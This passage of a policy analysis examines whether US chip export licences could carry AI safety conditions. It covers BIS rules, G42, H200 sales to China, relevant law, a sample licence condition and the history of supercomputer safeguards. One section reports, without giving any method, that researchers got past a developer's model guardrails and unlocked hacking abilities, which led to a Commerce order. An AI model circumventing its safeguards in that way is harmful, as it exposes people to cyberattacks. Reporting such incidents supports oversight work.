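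The evidence that export licences led G42 to publish its safety framework is much weaker, because G42 had another reason to do so. In May 2024 it was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish such frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Companies with little to gain from chip officials also published frameworks. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did so at about the same time as G42, and none of them needed Washington's approval to buy chips at home. Naver, a South Korean signatory, had published one in 2024, and South Korea was later among the 18 partners that faced no cap.

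G42's framework also didn't count towards its approval under the rules. A framework was not among the 19 guidelines for validated end users, and keeping G42's 2026 approval depends on whether it becomes a US company. G42 may still have signed in Seoul partly to look trustworthy to Washington, and a confidential licence could require a framework. But the public record supports the Seoul promise more than chip policy as the reason for the framework. Even a proven link to chip policy would show only that the prospect of chips led G42 to produce a document. Showing that G42 implemented the framework would take evidence that it delayed or changed a model because of its tests.

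### Payment for sales to China

The US government has asked for money in return for allowing some chip sales to China. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain weaker chips there. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 if the government received 25 percent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China has no payment terms. The US government instead collects money through a 25 percent import tariff. The rule covers only chips exported from the United States and tested there first, so H200s made in Taiwan have to enter the country on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a tariff on imports avoids that problem.

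Other terms in the rule protect US customers. The seller must show that the exports will not delay any US order or take up factory capacity that US buyers need. For each chip model, the total computing power sent to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what US customers have received. The seller must also name any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These conditions apply mainly to the seller, and the Chinese buyer's main duties are to guard the chips and check its own customers.

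The laboratory test is the requirement most relevant to safety. The lab must have no stake in the sale and choose its own sample of chips from each batch, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. BIS could write similar independence rules for laboratories that evaluate AI models, but the testing itself would be much harder. A lab can measure a chip's speed and compare it with the application, but a test that finds no dangerous ability in a model may have missed one.

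### Investment and political alignment

A draft rule of March 2026 would have tied very large chip orders to investment in the United States or to security guarantees. The changes BIS announced in November do not include this, so investment is still required only in particular deals.

Under the American AI Exports Program, by contrast, the Commerce Department invites groups of US companies to offer foreign customers a complete package of chips, models, applications and cybersecurity. The government helps the chosen groups with financing and diplomacy. CSET interprets the July 2025 executive order behind the program as part of a strategy built on guardrails, compliance and enforceable oversight.

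The program could spread safety practices without requiring them, because a customer that uses a leading US developer's model gets one already tested under that developer's own framework. This would not affect models the customer trained on the same chips.

In December 2025 the State Department also launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres. In a 2026 letter, the US told partners to choose between US and Chinese initiatives. Siding with the US does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore joined Pax Silica at the start, and less than a year later BIS put it on the list of countries that need a licence.

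Demands for loyalty could also compete with safety conditions. A foreign government will change its policies only so much to get chips, and Washington might have to use most of that leverage to keep it away from Chinese suppliers.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS has had trouble controlling chips after delivery. In May 2026 it confirmed that companies headquartered in China needed a licence for advanced chips wherever the companies were located. But it let data centres that might already hold chips without a proper licence keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

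The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS (2026). Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to supply chips that it knows will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The owner or operator of a data centre that starts serving these customers later also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale.

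Morrison Foerster notes that sites count together if they are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between two connected buildings. Shops and social networks that use the chips only to recommend products or posts are exempt. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule took effect on 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they face restrictions on future exports.

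In the Malaysian example, the company would need a licence to import its 1,000 H200s. Once the chips were running, it would need a second licence to rent more than 757 of them to Chinese companies, which BIS would consider case by case.

This is the strongest example so far of a continuing condition on chips that a foreign company already owns. It depends on what the operator does after delivery, so the operator has a reason to keep checking its customers. BIS could in principle use the same method for safety by requiring a new licence when a data centre starts to host a large training run. But BIS and data-centre operators would find it harder to judge a model evaluation than to check how many chips a customer rents or where it has its headquarters.

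In Malaysia and the four other countries that the rule added to the licence list, BIS does not require licences for sales to US companies that meet certain reporting rules. A US cloud company that meets those rules could open a data centre next to the Malaysian one without applying for a licence. A safety condition attached to licences would then apply to the Malaysian company but not to its US competitor, whichever had the better safety practices.

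The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion. Besides the trade penalties on the country itself, it may temporarily ban exports to foreign companies involved in evasion, or put them on the Entity List, which bars them from buying controlled US goods without a licence. Commerce can add more countries to the licence list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A government that wanted chips would therefore have good reason to police its data centres. But the rule has been in force for less than three weeks and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how governments have responded.

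The conditions fall into these types:

| Type of condition | What the buyer, seller or government must do | Where it appears | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Guard data centres, vet staff, protect model weights, pass yearly outside checks | AI Diffusion Rule, for validated end users | After approval, but BIS never enforced it |
| Diversion | Screen customers and name remote users from eight places | January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China | Before export and afterwards |
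| Diversion | Get a licence before providing more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other embargoed countries | November 2026 rule | For as long as the chips are in use |
| Human rights | Prevent use for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic data collection | AI Diffusion Rule, for validated end users | After approval, but BIS never enforced it |
| Investment | Build or finance US data centres to match those in the UAE | US–UAE agreement of May 2025 | Over the life of the agreement |
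| Payment | Pay a 25 percent tariff on chips passing through the United States | H200 sales to China | Before export |
| US supply | Serve US customers first and limit China's share | January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China | Before export |
| Political alignment | Cut ties with Chinese suppliers | US pressure on G42 | Before approval |
| Political alignment | Become a US company, or apply again | July 2026 rule on the UAE | By 6 April 2027 |
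| AI safety | Nothing on frontier safety frameworks, model evaluations or AI incident reports | The 19 guidelines of the AI Diffusion Rule and the January 2026 rule on China | Does not apply |

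## What safety standard could the United States attach, and on what authority?

No court has decided whether BIS may attach a safety condition to a chip licence. The answer depends mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the Commerce Department to control exports of civilian goods with military uses.

### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

Under the Act's statement of policy, section 4811 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, officials may restrict exports that would strengthen another country's military at the expense of US security, or when doing so is necessary to "further significantly" US foreign policy. The section then lists more specific purposes, a few of which could support a safety condition.

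One purpose of US export controls is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which fits a rule about models that could help someone make a pathogen. Another is to protect critical infrastructure, but only against activities "undertaken specifically to cause" serious disruption. That wording covers a hacker who uses a model to shut down a power grid, but it excludes accidents and does not easily cover a developer that releases a model without checking whether it could be used that way. The broadest purpose is to carry out US foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. If a president made safe AI development abroad a foreign policy goal, a safety condition could serve that purpose.

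The same statement also limits BIS. Officials must consider the effect on the US economy before imposing controls, and may restrict exports only as much as necessary. Where foreign suppliers widely offer the same goods, the United States should impose controls on its own only to protect specific interests. Officials may use the Act only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the statement, which include keeping US companies competitive. Read literally, that requirement would rule out most controls, since nearly all of them cause some US company to lose sales.

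BIS has wide discretion over licences. Under section 4813, the Commerce Secretary can require them. The Secretary can also attach conditions to licences and suspend them, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional authorities*, a summary of the section. The U.S. Code also lets the Secretary notify a single company that it needs a licence and take any other necessary action that no law prohibits. Congress did not limit the subjects that licence conditions may cover.

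Congress did set some practical limits. Under the Act's licensing provisions in the U.S. Code, BIS may not charge a fee for considering an application, so it would have to review a foreign developer's safety framework at its own expense. Congress also asked, but did not require, BIS to decide most applications within 30 days. An official could read a framework in that time, but a test of a model that does not exist yet could only be required as a continuing condition of the license.

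### Human rights as a precedent

BIS already restricts exports for reasons unrelated to foreign armies. A US company needs a crime-control licence to sell restraints or fingerprinting equipment to police in many countries, and BIS can refuse the licence if the buyer is likely to use the equipment to abuse people. Since 2020 BIS has also considered human rights when licensing most other controlled goods.

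The most useful court case is *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, decided by the D.C. Circuit in 2022. The Commerce Department had put Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour, which the company denies. Changji argued that the Act ties the list to weapons, terrorism, military threats and critical infrastructure, and mentions human rights only in a different paragraph. The court found this argument unlikely to succeed, reasoning that protecting human rights is one of the Act's purposes and that the Secretary's power to take other necessary action is broad enough to serve it. In 2023, BIS added human rights to its criteria for the list, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2023).

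The same reasoning would cover AI safety if the government treated it as foreign policy. But Commerce accused Changji of abusing people, whereas a developer that skips an evaluation may have harmed nobody. The human rights guideline for validated end users, which BIS never enforced, was a closer precedent because it required data centres to prevent abuses.

### Would a safety condition survive a legal challenge?

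Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, which would make a safety condition harder to challenge. A company could still claim that BIS had acted outside its powers, but to win it would have to show that BIS had broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the Act. The Changji judges deferred to the government because the case concerned foreign affairs. Quoting an earlier case, they also compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football, and the Supreme Court repeated the comparison in 2025. The Act does not clearly ban safety conditions, and that may be enough for the government to win.

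The challenger's best argument would be that the condition was not necessary, since a chip licence is a roundabout way to make a foreign company test its software. The Supreme Court has also become suspicious of agencies that claim sweeping new powers from general wording, and using chip sales to regulate AI development around the world would invite that suspicion. If the buyer were a US cloud company, it could add a constitutional claim, for example that BIS was forcing it to publish opinions about risk. Congress's exemption does not block constitutional claims.

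A condition that covered only what customers do with the licensed chips would probably survive a legal challenge, because it would resemble the end-use conditions that BIS already imposes. BIS would have a weaker case if it regulated models that a customer trained elsewhere, or held up a private company's order until a parliament passed a law. Few companies are likely to sue, because they will need BIS's approval for their next order. A change of policy is a bigger threat to a safety condition than a lawsuit. BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, without a court order.

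### The June 2026 cut-off

The Commerce Department stretched its powers much further in June 2026, when it used export controls against a US developer because of a weakness in its models' safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the company's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

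According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another US company had warned officials that researchers had found a way past the models' guardrails. The bypass gave access to the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

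On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy.

Lutnick cited a section of the Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner. The firm also pointed out that BIS had long told companies that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, claiming that the order exceeded the government's legal authority.

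The order worked much like a safety condition, because it made foreign access depend on how good a model's safeguards were. But the government published no standard, so neither Anthropic nor a foreign customer could have known beforehand how good the safeguards had to be. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warned that unless the government considered broader safety rules, Commerce might be left with one-off private orders like this one. With a written licence condition, the buyer would at least know the requirements before the chips arrived.

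### What Washington asks of US developers

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which created a voluntary review of new models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. One clause states that this part of the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

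That clause would not stop BIS from writing a safety condition for chips, because another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. But the review would be hard to use abroad. The NSA is unlikely to share a classified test with a Malaysian start-up, and few foreign developers would want to hand an unreleased model to a US intelligence agency. The test also covers hacking but not biological weapons.

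Even in the United States, outsiders know little about the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration in September to publish its framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that nobody has published criteria for trusted partners. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as outside assessors. BIS could more easily attach a standard with outside assessors to a licence, especially if the assessors published the parts that were not secret.

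The other federal initiative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team should confirm that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should check this too, and an independent board committee should oversee everything and make sure the company fixes any problems.

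Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is public and two pages long, and an auditor could check much of it. Nvidia, which would be the seller in many chip deals, has already signed it. As Mascellino describes the accord, however, it does not specify which test results should stop a release, and it does not require companies to report incidents to a government.

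State laws do impose binding duties. Since January 2026, California has required developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

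The federal government wants to curb state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state rules that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls inconsistent and costly. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

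Members of Congress have also drafted bills. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If Congress passed the Senate draft, BIS would have a binding federal standard to apply abroad.

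### Binding duties in the EU and South Korea

The EU's AI Act covers powerful models on the EU market wherever their developers are based. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice adds detail and calls for a written safety framework. Most leading Western developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

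South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

| Rules | Models covered | Testing | Incident reports | Penalty |
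|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Those above a secret threshold for hacking ability | Government access for up to 30 days | None | None, voluntary |
| September 2026 accord | Signatories' frontier models | Internal monitoring and an outside auditor or evaluator | None to a government | None, voluntary |
| California | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developer's own, under its published framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
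| New York, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developer's own, under its published framework | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Required, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Without undue delay | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ operations | Risk assessment | A system for handling incidents | Up to 30 million won |

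The computing threshold greatly affects who is covered. If one developer rented all 1,000 of the Malaysian company's H200s and ran them at full theoretical speed, it would pass the EU threshold in about four months but take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and South Korea. A condition that used the higher threshold would therefore rarely apply to a data centre of this size.

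### Demanding abroad what is voluntary at home

A foreign buyer could ask why it must accept evaluations that US federal law does not require of OpenAI or Google. If the US government thought the evaluations were essential, it would presumably require them at home too. The buyer might conclude that the condition exists to protect US companies from competition, or that the government will soon lose interest in it. Either belief would give the buyer a reason to do no more than the minimum.

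Such unequal demands have precedents. The United States, which has nuclear weapons, has no treaty obligation to accept inspections of its own nuclear plants. But since 1978 it has generally required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities before it will sell them reactors or fuel. The EU required countries that wanted to join to protect minorities, although it had no common standard for its existing members.

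The Supreme Court has let the government set a condition on aid to foreign organizations that it could not set for US ones. In 2013 the Court ruled that the government could not require US charities to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for AIDS funding, but in 2020 it ruled that the government could require this of the charities' legally separate foreign affiliates.

These cases show that the demand is possible, but they do not fully answer the objection that buyers may not take it seriously. Most of the nuclear buyers had signed a treaty that gave nuclear powers different duties from other states, and AI has no such treaty. A foreign developer can also point to a US rival that sells the same product without the same legal duty.

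The objection has weakened since California's law took effect, because BIS could ask a Malaysian developer for roughly what California already asks of Anthropic. But Washington would then be imposing on foreign developers the kind of rule that the White House is trying to stop US states from imposing. BIS could partly avoid this inconsistency by also accepting compliance with EU rules, which would make the demand look less like an American invention. The Trump administration has often criticised European technology rules and would probably dislike that option. A binding federal law would be the best answer to the objection.

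### A specimen condition

Suppose BIS approved the Malaysian company's order for 1,000 H200s and wanted to attach a safety condition. It could combine the EU's computing threshold, California's reporting deadlines and the accord's outside evaluator:

1. The exporter may ship the chips in four batches of 250. It may send each batch after the first only when BIS has confirmed that the operator is meeting this condition.
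2. The operator must not let anyone use the chips to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations in total, including computing done elsewhere, unless the developer has signed a contract with the terms in paragraph 3. The operator must follow the same terms if it trains such a model itself.
3. Before training starts, the developer must publish a safety framework that names the test results that would stop a release. Before release, an evaluator with no financial stake in the model must test whether it could help people to make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The developer must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger, to an authority that the Malaysian government names. If there is no such authority, it must report to the operator.
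4. The operator must keep a signed statement from the evaluator for five years. It must suspend any developer that breaks the contract, and tell BIS within 30 days.
5. A developer that meets the EU's duties for models with systemic risk does not have to meet paragraph 3 separately.
6. These duties last for as long as the operator has the chips.

The operator has the clearest legal duties because the licence would name it. Under its *Issuance of licenses*, BIS relies on the statements in an application when it grants a licence, so the exporter could submit the operator's written acceptance and standard rental contract with the application. If either proved false, BIS would have grounds for action against the company responsible.

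BIS could also write the condition into the description of the permitted use. A licence covers only the uses described in the application, and conditions can narrow it further. If the application described the use as training that meets the condition, an operator that ignored the condition would be using the chips outside the licence.

Developers would owe their duties to the operator under the rental contract, and BIS would have little direct power over them. BIS could put a developer on the Entity List, but usually the operator would have to act first, by cutting off a paying customer. A developer could also understate how much computing it had used at other data centres, so someone would have to check its figures. A start-up that rented 200 chips would need more than a year and a half at full speed to reach the threshold, so it would usually have no duties.

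The Malaysian government would not be a party to the licence, so BIS could not require it to name an authority, investigate incidents or punish developers. Washington would have to ask for this separately, perhaps through the assurances that the State Department already seeks about the use of exported goods. It could offer to drop the licence requirement for Malaysia in return. That would be a considerable incentive, but Washington would lose its main way of enforcing the condition on later orders.

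## What happened when supercomputers were sold abroad on conditions?

In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government let some foreign customers buy supercomputers only if they promised in writing to limit who used them and for what. This is the closest precedent for a safety condition on AI chips, because the conditions applied to computing itself and continued after delivery.

### The arrangement with Japan

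The US company Cray Research released its first supercomputer in the mid-1970s, and Japanese companies could build comparable machines by the early 1980s. In 1984 the US and Japanese governments negotiated a "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan" for exports to every country except their own and Canada. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes a loose system of informal guidelines in which US makers negotiated with a group of agencies led by the Commerce Department. Japan set up a similar system.

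The United States and Japan were the only supplier countries, but their agreement only partly stopped buyers from playing one off against the other. In 1986 India was deadlocked with Washington over a supercomputer and began to show interest in a Japanese one. The United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale, but within weeks Washington was complaining that Japan had broken them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. US makers also complained that Japan's loose enforcement of the guidelines let its companies sell in markets closed to Americans.

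Johnston still thinks the controls were effective until the mid to late 1980s. The machines were large, makers produced few of them, and buyers needed the maker's support for a long time after delivery. The supplier could withhold that support from a buyer who broke the conditions. BIS has much less to withhold once H200s are running somewhere like Kuala Lumpur.

### What buyers signed

The main instrument was the Security Safeguard Plan. When an exporter applied for a licence, the Commerce Department and other agencies reviewed the application and told the exporter which safeguards they wanted. The buyer then signed a plan accepting them, and Commerce issued the licence on that condition. Sometimes the buyer's government had to certify the plan too.

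The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out the standard text, in a version from 2006 or later. The buyer had to:

- use the computer only for activities that BIS had approved, and never for nuclear explosives, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles that could carry them
- get permission before upgrading the machine, moving it or selling it on
- keep it in a secure building with round-the-clock monitoring
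- keep logs of who used it, and store them for at least two years
- inspect programs where necessary, and remove any that broke the licence conditions
- keep out nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria unless the US government agreed
- block remote use unless BIS had authorised it
- report security breaches to the exporter, and let US officials inspect the site, the programs and the logs at short notice

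About 90 percent of licences for countries that concerned the US government came with this standard plan, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Military buyers, universities and research institutes faced closer scrutiny. If people at another site could run their own programs on the machine, BIS could require someone responsible for that site to sign as well.

The strictest safeguards kept the buyer away from the machine. *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla, 1996) describes US technicians employed by the manufacturer running the computer in a separate, secure building. The buyer received only the results. A licence could also provide for remote electronic monitoring.

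The rules on remote use would be worth copying. They restricted "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or run a program. Entering a bank transaction into an approved program did not count. A chip licence could draw the same line between customers who train models on rented chips and those who only send questions to a finished model. The plans also show that a licence can restrict remote users of a particular machine, even though BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing over a network was not in itself an export.

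### The Cray at India's weather service

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, and US officials feared that India would use it for weapons or let the Soviet Union study it. The talks stalled for a year over safeguards. The Christian Science Monitor reported that by December 1986 the United States had apparently stopped insisting that Americans operate the computer or make surprise inspections, because India considered both an infringement of its sovereignty.

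The United States and India signed agreements in October 1987. Washington refused to sell the two-processor Cray that India had asked for and instead offered a weaker, single-processor model, the X-MP/14, in a $20 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The machine went to the National Medium Range Weather Forecasting Centre in New Delhi.

In May 1992 Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness" at the centre. The Times of India reported that aircraft engineers had been turned away when they came to use the Cray for urgent calculations on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, retold the story from Cray officials, who cited it as proof that their safeguards worked.

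Cray had a motive to repeat the story that Indian aircraft engineers were refused access to the supercomputer, because it was trying to sell India a second machine. The Indian press had no such motive and reported the refusal as a grievance, which makes the account more believable. The United States was helping India with the same aircraft, and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's letter to President Reagan, published by the National Security Archive (1987), named the supercomputer and the aircraft together as symbols of cooperation. If the account is accurate, the safeguards kept out even engineers whose project the United States supported.

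It is less clear who turned them away. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the machine was under "direct US security" until 1994, which is hard to reconcile with the concession reported in 1986. Perhaps Americans controlled access while Indians ran the forecasts, but neither account describes this arrangement.

The case suggests that a supplier's staff can enforce a condition when they are in the building and able to refuse a user on the spot. Nobody had to find the violation in a log months later or decide whether it justified a diplomatic quarrel. But the engineers were easy to stop because they were outsiders and apparently said what they wanted. A guard would have had more trouble recognising a weapons calculation that one of the centre's own forecasters submitted as weather research. The protection also ended when the Americans left.

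### The sale that failed

Cray built the second machine, worth $10 million, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The US and Indian governments argued for two years over how to keep it out of nuclear weapons work. The United States wanted to place Cray representatives at the institute, but India refused (Halan, 1993, *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*). India gave up on the purchase in December 1992, and Cray ended up using the machine to test spare parts.

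By then India had an alternative, because a government centre had introduced its own supercomputer, the Param, in October 1991. It linked as many as 256 small, widely available processors and cost about $350,000. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times more powerful than the Cray that India had tried to buy, and that two Russian research institutes were among the Param's customers.

The Param was not a full replacement for a Cray. One of the engineers who moved the weather centre's forecasting program onto it said that it did not give exact results, though this engineer had since joined Cray's parent company. The head of the Indian centre replied that the program had been written for a Cray. Even India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own supercomputer, told Martin and Raghuram that it wanted a Cray for its fastest work.

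The most effective safeguard, on-site staff from the seller's country, burdened both sides. India accepted US security at a weather office but refused to have Cray staff at a leading research institute, and Cray lost the sale. A foreign AI developer would probably also object to US observers, and it would have more at stake because its model weights and methods are trade secrets.

### Country tiers

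In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted the world into four tiers. It measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists the rules:

| Tier | Countries | When a seller needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | Never |
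| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 for military or weapons-related buyers |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Virtual embargo |

The government also handed much of the checking to sellers. A company that wanted to ship a 5,000-MTOPS computer to Russia now decided for itself whether the customer was civilian. If it thought so, it needed no licence, and the customer did not have to sign a safeguard plan.

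The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for these computers in the 1995 fiscal year. Two years later it approved 42, although exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330 over the same period. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China received 77 powerful computers and India received 19, all without individual licences. Safeguard plans were still as detailed as before, but few new buyers had to sign one.

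The self-screening soon failed. In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy announced that the ministry had obtained US supercomputers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. The seller, Silicon Graphics, said that Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science. Johnston notes that the laboratory described its work on nuclear explosives on its own website, and that the Commerce Department had listed it as a weapons facility in a handbook for exporters. The US government had already refused two other companies' requests to sell supercomputers to the same ministry. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law for shipping 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

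Congress responded with a law that President Clinton signed in November 1997. Sellers had to tell Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and any of five agencies then had 10 days to require a licence. Commerce also had to visit every such machine after delivery.

### What the auditors found

GAO reported in 1998 that these visits, called post-shipment verifications, showed where a computer was but not how it was used. Officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told the auditors that users could easily hide how they were really using the computer, and that the officials who made the visits had no training in computers. Experts could have found out how a computer was used by examining its internal records, but this would have been costly and intrusive.

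Most of the other safeguards had lapsed. Commerce officials said they might have read computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and they considered monitoring safeguard plans to be ultimately the exporter's job. But exporters often knew little themselves, and one company's records listed the end use of several computers only as "resale".

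Some governments would not let US officials in. Britain, France and Germany carried out the checks themselves and sent Washington the results. China allowed none until June 1998, when it accepted visits under certain conditions.

The GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) covers the first year of compulsory visits. US companies had exported 390 computers to tier 3 countries, and Commerce had completed checks on 104, or 27 percent. Most of the gap was in China:

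| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| All | 390 | 104 |

Of the 190 unchecked computers in China, 105 had arrived before the June 1998 arrangement, and another 82 had arrived without the Chinese certificate that Commerce needed for a visit. Commerce told the auditors that trying to see these machines would be futile.

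Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, but this meant only that an official had seen each computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. Another check, still unfinished, suggested that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user. The checks could therefore catch a computer that had gone to the wrong owner, but they were a weak test of whether the right owner was complying with the export terms.

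The advance notices worked better. Sellers reported 938 planned exports between February 1998 and March 1999, and the agencies demanded a licence for 101 of them. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. All 16 approved buyers had to follow a safeguard plan. Nine of the planned exports were to customers who had already received powerful computers without a licence or government review. Some sellers avoided the process by withdrawing the application and shipping a computer just under 2,000 MTOPS instead.

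### Why the regime faded

The thresholds fell behind as computers got faster. Until 1993 the government classed computers rated at 195 MTOPS or more as supercomputers. GAO's 1998 report rates a personal computer with a Pentium II chip at 408. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 2,000 in 1993, and in 1999 it announced tier 3 limits of 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones. According to the Federal Register (2002), by March 2002 exporters were filing post-shipment reports on tier 3 sales only above 85,000 MTOPS. That was more than 40 times the level at which Congress had ordered the visits to start.

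Buyers could also get more computing power by adding processors to a machine after delivery, often without the maker's knowledge, or by linking many ordinary computers into a cluster, much as India had done with the Param. Johnston cites 1997 reports that Chinese buyers had bought machines of about 1,900 MTOPS and added circuit boards to take them well past 2,000. The auditors asked US agencies about such upgrades, but the agencies gave them no evidence that countries of concern had broken the rules in this way.

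The government's main justification for loosening the controls was a 1995 Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997. GAO objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for this conclusion. It found that US companies dominated foreign sales and that Japan and Germany had similar controls, so tier 3 countries could not easily buy such machines elsewhere. Advances in technology would eventually have weakened the controls, but in 1996 the government loosened them faster than foreign competition required.

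Each increase in the threshold weakened the safeguards that remained. Commerce argued against visiting the older computers in China because many would no longer have needed a licence after the planned 1999 increase. The advance notices ended in March 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. In April 2006 BIS adopted a new measure of performance and deleted the section of its regulations on these computers (*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, Federal Register, 2006). The safeguard plan moved to another part of the regulations, where CustomsMobile still showed it in August 2026.

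A safety condition tied to a fixed figure for total processing performance (TPP) would become outdated in the same way, although today's rules at least add up the chips in a data centre. The 1996 rules mostly applied to individual computers, as the seller shipped them.

### Did it work?

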